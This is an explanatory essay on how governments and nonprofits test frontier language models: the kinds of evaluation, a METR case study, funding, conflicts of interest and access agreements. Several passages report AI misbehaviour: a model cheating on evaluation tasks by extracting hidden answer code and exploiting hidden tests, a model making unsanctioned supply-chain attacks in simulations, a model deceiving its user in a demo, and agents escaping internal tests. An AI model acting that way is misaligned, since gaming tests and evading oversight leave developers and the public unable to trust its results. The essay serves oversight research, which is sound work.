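# Public testing of frontier language models by governments and independent evaluators: what it can verify and its limits

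## What outside testing of a language model is, and who does it

Outside testing of a language model is testing by people who did not build it. Government institutes and a few nonprofits do most of this work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They look for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also try to get past the model's safeguards and watch for behavior that neither its users nor its maker asked for. Some tests take place before the model is released to the public, and others take place after. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model and decides on its release, runs similar tests and chooses which results to publish. Outside evaluators give governments and the public a second source of information about the model.

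The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first government body of its kind, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. It described a test as a "snapshot" of what one system can do and where it is weak. A month later, in *Our First Year*, the institute's director and its chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

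### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes by adding one piece, then calculating again. The calculation uses the model's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

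During training, the developer periodically saves the model's weights. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and two checkpoints of one model can behave differently. Because the company may keep training the model after the tests begin, an evaluator has to know which checkpoint it has. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" versions to gain time, but it regards how similar a proxy must be as an open scientific question.

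Outside evaluators usually test a closed model through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive its replies while the company keeps the weights. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide this text from ordinary users, but it can help testers interpret a result. For example, if the reasoning mentions an answer key in a nearby file, a correct answer may not reflect the model's ability.

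On its own, a model only produces text. A scaffold is software that repeatedly runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. A model working in a scaffold is called an agent. The same model can succeed in one scaffold and fail in another, so a score on an agent test measures the model and scaffold together. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance.

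Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, checks who holds an account and monitors use. When it releases the model, it publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the risks it sees. System cards often include a summary of outside tests, which is all that many readers see of an evaluator's work.

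### Four jobs with one name

People in the field use "evaluation" for four different jobs, and an evaluator can do one well but learn little about the others.

Measuring capability means finding out what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most from it. Evaluators may ask the model hundreds of questions and grade the answers with software. They may have an agent try to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text (the "flag") to prove it succeeded. Or they may run a human uplift study, which compares how far volunteers get using the AI with how far others get using existing tools such as internet search. AISI uses all three methods but warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because a set of graded questions does not resemble the way people use a model.

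Safeguard testers attack a model's protections to see whether they hold. A refusal is a good result in these tests, but it gets in the way of a capability test, because a model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to. An evaluator doing both kinds of test therefore needs two versions of the model, one with the safeguards off for capability tests and one with them exactly as the public will encounter them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes that the results of attacks on safeguards depend heavily on the attackers' skill, and that the most dangerous methods may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying.

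Observing propensity means watching what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it could do. In September 2026 AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The evaluators wanted to know how often the model would do this unasked; its ability to do so was not in doubt. Elicitation is useful in a capability test but can spoil a propensity test, because a tester who pushes the model toward a behavior can't learn how often it would have happened anyway. Government institutes keep the types of test separate for such reasons. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the institutes' international network, NAAIMES, mainly covers capability tests and leaves safeguard tests, propensity tests and uplift studies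 to other documents.

Checking a developer's claims differs from other kinds of outside testing because its subject is the company. The evaluator takes a developer's assertion, for example that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, and asks whether the evidence supports it. Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to do this, including rerunning the company's tests, reviewing their design, and tracing the argument from the results to the decision to release. The last two can be done without using the model. But the Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it does work under stress.

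This fourth job has grown quickly. METR (2026), a US nonprofit, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a separate pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the London-based group Apollo Research, goes further by proposing that the developer state its safety claims and that outsiders working inside the company try to verify or falsify them.

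### One evaluation from handover to report

In June 2026, METR published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The test is a good example to examine in detail, partly because the way it went wrong is instructive.

Evaluators and developers agree on terms before an evaluation starts. For example, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published text because the company was sharing sensitive information.

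Testers then prepare, ideally before the model arrives, because a planned release date leaves little time. AISI documents its methods and scoring rules and drafts the report in advance, so that staff can start testing as soon as they have access. It estimates that a round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Full attacks by experts, or studies with human volunteers, can take several weeks.

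The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, and let METR read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its own coding scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire METR had used in its pilot on company risk.

METR ran the model on its suite of software tasks to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

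Someone then has to check how the model succeeded. METR detected more cheating than it had seen from any public model in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests it would be graded on.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon varied widely depending on how it scored the same cheating attempts. Its usual rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

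METR declined to treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach "Critical", the capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework for an AI that improves AI. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company whose model it was testing.

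The last steps are the developer's review and publication. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this in its own report and asked readers not to take the exercise for "robust formal oversight". A similar disclosure is worth looking for in any other evaluation.

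### Who does the testing

The practice is new. The first entry in METR's list of evaluations, dated March 2023, covers tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude that METR ran in partnership with the companies while it was part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Apollo Research, founded that May, had prepared a demonstration for the summit in which a language model under pressure deceived its user (Apollo Research, 2024). Britain launched its institute around the time of the summit, and the United States announced one too. The American institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. By November 2024, Ilott and Leung counted ten such institutes, and AISI had evaluated 16 models.

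AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, does the widest range of testing of any government tester. It said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its publications up to October 2026 cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, whether models act as their developers intend, and how chatbots influence people. It withholds some results because they contain sensitive material.

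The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, now lists it on its website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center concentrates on risks to national security, above all cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

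Outsiders cannot see much of that work. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026), *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed. The center's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It still issues guidance, including a draft on how to measure uplift, on which NIST is taking comments until February 2027.

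The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs from both because it supervises general-purpose models under a law, the EU's AI Act. Much of its influence on testing comes from what it expects of other people's tests. According to NAAIMES, the code of practice that accompanies the law requires reproducible evaluations and evidence that their results hold outside the test. The office gets technical help from outsiders, including METR.

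METR mostly tests how much a model can do on its own, especially in software and AI research. Of the 15 entries on METR's list up to September 2026, 12 describe partnerships with developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work but accepts free access and usage credits, which it also uses for its own research.

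Apollo Research specializes in scheming, its word for an AI that covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether training rewards scheming and whether anyone would notice it in the model's reasoning. Transluce, a US nonprofit research lab, studies deception and manipulation by models, rogue agents and child safety. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets its own six-week stay at the company for early December 2026. That stay belongs to the fourth job, since Transluce's staff will judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests measure what they are meant to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings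 of models.

The remaining outside testers are university researchers and civil-society groups. They seldom get a model before release, so they work mainly with public products and open-weight models. They still influence official testing because they write many of the public benchmarks and much of the methodology. NAAIMES expects most outside evaluators to begin with a survey of public benchmarks. Its guide does not cover agent tests, for which it refers evaluators to academic papers, among other sources.

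## Why test with public money, and who should do the testing

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who set up AISI, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The case for public testing usually starts from that complaint, but the complaint is only a reason for someone other than the developer to do the testing. A nonprofit funded by donations would meet that requirement as well as a government would, so spending taxes on testing needs further justification.

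### What public money could buy

A developer benefits from good results, and it also picks the tests, decides how much effort to put into them and writes the system card, so the results can be flattering even if nobody lies. Companies do sometimes act on bad news about their own products. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's networks. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, grants that people see this as an attempt to be responsible, but objects that it left a decision about everyone's safety to a few executives.

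The economic argument for public funding is that a test result is expensive to produce but almost free to share. If one bank pays to find out whether a model can break into a corporate network, every other bank can use the answer, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies such as the defense contractor Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for clients. But a client pays to learn whether a product will meet its own needs, and has little reason to pay to learn whether the product would help a stranger make anthrax. Donors cover part of this gap. The argument for public funding holds only if the tester publishes the results, because unpublished results benefit only those with access to them.

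Some tests require classified knowledge, which donors cannot buy. A grader may need it to judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. AISI recruits from the British intelligence agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was a senior AI officer at one of them, GCHQ. But this argument for government testing applies only to a narrow range of work. Testing whether a chatbot leaks personal data, for example, doesn't require a security clearance.

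A single tester can also run the same tests on rival models. The AI Security Institute did this for cyberattack skills and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such comparisons are useful and hard to piece together from system cards, because developers use different tasks and budgets. The tester doesn't have to be a government, however. Four rival developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its pilot on company risk, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But all the rivals must be willing to give the tester access, which probably rules out the rivals themselves. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, but Curi reports that some people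 think the competition is too fierce for that.

### What developers leave untested

The remaining argument is that some harms attract no commercial testing. The best evidence is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. It looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. It scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context).

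Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64, but part of that gap probably comes from the method. The team searched for outside studies subject by subject, so a developer's report that ignored bias would score zero for bias, while an outside study that ignored it would not be counted under that subject. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was.

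Some companies also report less than they once did, which is harder to explain away. Meta reported on bias in some detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest. Developers know how to report environmental costs, but such reporting fell sharply across the field after the third quarter of 2023. In ten interviews, developers' staff gave reasons. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that the environment had become a sensitive subject and that companies would rather say nothing than look bad.

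Public testers have so far mostly studied dangers, such as biological weapons, that fall outside the seven subjects Reuel and colleagues covered. The study therefore left out reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research. Academics did much of the outside work on bias. More testing, whoever pays for it, would not reveal how much electricity a training run used or what a content moderator earns. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned moderation and data labor, and outsiders had almost nothing to add because the information is in the companies' files. Governments can fund tests of bias or privacy, but they would have to require companies to disclose information about energy and labor.

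### The objections

Public testing is expensive, and governments struggle to hire for it. AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up pay packages worth millions. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. In the United States, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had lost about 420 employees by May 2025. The tests are also getting more expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) covers a briefing in which AISI argued that low-budget evaluations can underestimate what a model can do. A poorly funded public tester could therefore report a dangerous model as a weak one.

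A small team can show that a safeguard fails, because that takes only one success. AISI has about 100 employees and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its attackers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Results like these are the usual reply to the cost objection, but they don't answer it fully. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability still takes a long and well-funded search.

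Politicians can pressure a public tester. In June 2026, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and by November it had stopped, the Associated Press reported. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among the reasons for giving the center more money, which is an awkward aim for a body that tests both American and Chinese models. Britain's AISI faces a similar risk because it belongs to DSIT, a government department that also runs a unit with up to £500 million to build up the country's own AI. Nobody has fully solved this problem, but it helps to have testers with different funders. METR kept publishing while CAISI was silent, and released its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

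Secrecy also weakens the case for publicly funded testing. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is plainly justified. The Times, for example, agreed not to name a chatbot that AISI's staff had tricked into giving instructions for making anthrax. But citizens who hear only that the government has examined a model must trust the government instead of the developer.

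Another risk is capture, in which a watchdog gradually comes to see things as the industry does. AISI has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their models, so it has reason to stay on good terms with them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Hatheway notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Industry support can also encourage capture. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI biosecurity lab, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in resources for it.

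AISI's conduct is decent evidence that it was not captured as of late 2026. Ian Hogarth, its chair and an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined, though keeping it would have made him far richer. The institute also published its unflattering finding on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks, which a captured agency would be reluctant to do. This evidence can't show what AISI would do if a company threatened to withhold its next model.

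Finally, an official test may reassure people more than it should. Hatheway argues that a review that cannot stop a release is not meaningful oversight. AISI says its tests are not safety certificates, but most people will only hear that the government tested the model. This false comfort is hard to measure in AI, but a team of economists has measured it in another field.

### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

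Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm. The plants chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with all 473 plants that appeared to fall under a part of the scheme in two industrial regions.

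The researchers randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. They assigned each plant under the new rules a random auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever the auditor found. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more and inaccurate ones less.

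The old audit system was nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would often have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which was already a sign that the audits were unreliable.

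Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

I think the finding about incentives carries over to AI, but the method is harder to copy.

 

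The experiment changed several things together, so Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much the central pool would have achieved without the repeat readings or the bonuses. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later, and the reading can be compared with a legal limit, which most AI tests don't have. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, while only a handful of organizations can test a frontier model. The dirtiest plants also had good reason to clean up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, whereas AISI has no comparable threat.

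The repeat readings are the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same checkpoint, without telling the first team in advance which ones. The choice of auditor is a harder problem. METR and AISI already take no fees from the companies they assess, but a developer can still decide who gets access to a model before release. Losing early access could hurt an evaluator whose work depends on it as much as losing a client would.

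### Ways to pay

AISI is the best-funded example of government staff doing the testing. The Times puts its government backing at £360 million, without saying over how many years, and the Associated Press comparison with CAISI's budget implies about $80 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The 2026 appropriation for CAISI, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*, provides "up to" $10 million, with no guaranteed minimum. Gates and Szakal put CAISI's current funding at $11 million and set out a request for $28 million in 2027, but they give no staff number. Public money can also pay people outside government through grants, for which AISI has more than £15 million.

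**Federally funded research centers** are American laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department use them as outside assessors in the classified cyber testing that a June 2026 executive order set up. Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. The centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The proposal concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. A more serious weakness is that the centers already work for the agencies whose judgment they would be checking, so they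 would be much less independent of the Pentagon than of OpenAI.

Donations provide most of METR's funding, though it also has a small contract from the European AI Office, and AISI is among its funders. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *Updates* reports that by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's yearly allocation. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Donors can move faster than a legislature, and no minister can tell METR to stop publishing. But donors can lose interest, and they aren't accountable to voters. METR also still has ties to the companies, because it accepts free access to their models.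 Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged this in *Quick takes*, an undated appeal to donors, where she wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

Charging developers for testing is appealing because they create the risk and have the money, and the budget would grow with the number of models. But it recreates the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where companies paid their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite similar trouble in finance, where one study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings diverged more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

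Developers could instead pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body would choose the testers and pay them from it. This option comes closest to the Gujarat design, but the researchers there raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test a levy on the plants. An AI levy would also fall on very few companies, each with lawyers and lobbyists, and a foreign company that releases its model weights for free might never pay.

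For tests that need classified knowledge, the only realistic testers are state staff and the research centers. For other tests, the Gujarat results suggest that where the money originally comes from matters less than who picks the tester and whether anyone checks the tester's work.

### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Affiliations, as well as money, can bias an evaluator. In 2026, critics attacked some outside testers, including people at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible catastrophe. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing testing groups as too close to the top developers.

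Critics point to METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. They also cite an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs. Others in the field argue that it has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to evaluate their models.

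The two complaints imply opposite biases. Someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, while someone with a spouse or old colleagues at the company might play it down. These biases don't cancel out, because they could affect different people or different reports. Curi's article names no finding that the critics say METR got wrong. That is some evidence that METR's findings are sound, but it is weaker evidence for a judgment, such as METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, than for a score that another team could reproduce.

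METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes's appeal said METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, within limits, but its current policy bars donations from employees of frontier companies. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Readers can then give a conclusion less weight, but they can't tell how much less unless someone without the same ties repeats the work, and few such people have the skill and the access.

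The White House prefers that the industry find ways to police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official told Curi. But if the objection to METR is that its staff are too close to the developers, having the developers do the testing themselves would not resolve it.

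## Getting the right to test: agreements, laws and terms

An unreleased model runs on computers that its developer controls, so outsiders can test it only if they have a voluntary agreement with the developer, a legal power to require access, or an invitation to work inside the company.

Under a voluntary agreement, an evaluator gets the access the developer has promised, usually for days or weeks before a release, and has little recourse if the developer breaks the promise. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that since GPT-4 the company has supported outside groups in testing early checkpoints with their own methods. A legal power lets a government demand access and punish a refusal, but the main such power, the European Union's, applies mostly to models already on the market. Evaluators inside a company can study training records and talk to staff as well as test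 the model, sometimes for months. However, they are there at the company's invitation, and in late 2026 no American law stopped a company from asking them to leave.

### The United States

CAISI, the American testing center, tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests before a model's release, assessments afterwards and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, so developers were willing to cooperate. But the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record what both sides intend and don't normally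 give either side a right to sue.

The right to test a model also doesn't oblige the tester to publish the results. The evidence that someone ordered CAISI to stop publishing is indirect. Beyond the reports Senator Budd cited in June, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News adds only that Congress began asking in August why the center's public reports had stopped.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, added a separate process for models with advanced cyber abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark and sets a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the models go to "trusted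 partners", early users such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The maximum of thirty days would be ample for a round of automated tests but could be tight for full attacks by experts. A developer that takes part also can't look up the threshold in advance. There is a case for keeping it secret, since a published benchmark would show attackers which skills the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from detecting whether the threshold is so high that a dangerous model could reach the public without the extra scrutiny, or so low that the government could delay a harmless one. The official who would have to admit such a mistake also helped set the threshold.

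The government finished the detailed framework for this process in August but decided not to release it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, which cites three people familiar with the discussions, reports that only participating companies will see the details. The framework is expected to contain the rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which largely determine how independent a test can be. Axios also reports that it is unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for that status, which would at least let excluded organizations find out why.

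Control of the center has meanwhile moved toward the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

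Critics quoted in the Associated Press story fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Neither news report names a finding that anyone changed, so the reports are evidence only of who could interfere. But outsiders have almost no chance of noticing interference at a center that doesn't publish. The center's leadership has also been weak. It had two directors between April and November, one of them for only days, and then an acting director who also runs its parent institute.

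Congress could strengthen the legal basis for testing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. That would give testers the most leverage, because a company that refused them access would be unlikely to get approval. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is less clear what a developer would have to prove.

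The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and by then developers will probably have replaced every model they now sell.

### Britain and the European Union

AISI depends on developers' goodwill even more than CAISI does. It has no regulatory power, so it can't make a developer give it a model or more time to test one. It offers companies skilled testers and, through its links to the intelligence agencies, knowledge that they can't easily buy. This has been enough to get it early access to many models, but it could lose that access to a better-placed rival. In September 2026 the US government asked to be shown new models first. An American developer could have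 agreed and made Britain wait without breaking any British law.

The European Commission has the powers that AISI lacks. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, which would give them legal backing that no agreement with a developer can provide.

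The act is weakest before a model's release, because it exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts the model on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption also covers incidents in which a company's agents escape from internal tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission can act against a model on sale but has much less power over one that a company is still training or using only internally.

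The code of practice that accompanies the act partly fills this gap. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for the gravest risks before releasing a model, in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Under the code, they should also give outside researchers free access after release, to help find risks that the first tests missed.

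Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the law. Europe has come close to making outside tests compulsory for companies that sign, but it lets the developer pick the evaluator. The same weakness ruined Gujarat's pollution audits, where the plant chose its auditor. The exception for a failed search could also become important, because few organizations can do this work and they could plausibly all be busy.

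### Working inside the company

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he said they would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised something similar.

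In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had started work on these terms. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the sensitive material and publish their conclusions, with whatever evidence they could share.

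*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

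OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, are narrower and vary by evaluator. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Within the limits agreed for that run, METR sets its own priorities and can test intermediate checkpoints, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire is to study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as oversight.

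Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo calls its right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

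Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

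Transluce will see at least one internal OpenAI model, but it can't publish any results about internal models. The committee will get the full report, so a serious finding would reach people with some authority over the company. The public would hear only about released models, which other researchers can already test to some extent. This restriction matters more than the six-week limit. The two sides already plan a longer visit for early 2027, but more time would not let Transluce warn the public about an internal model.

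### What critics asked for

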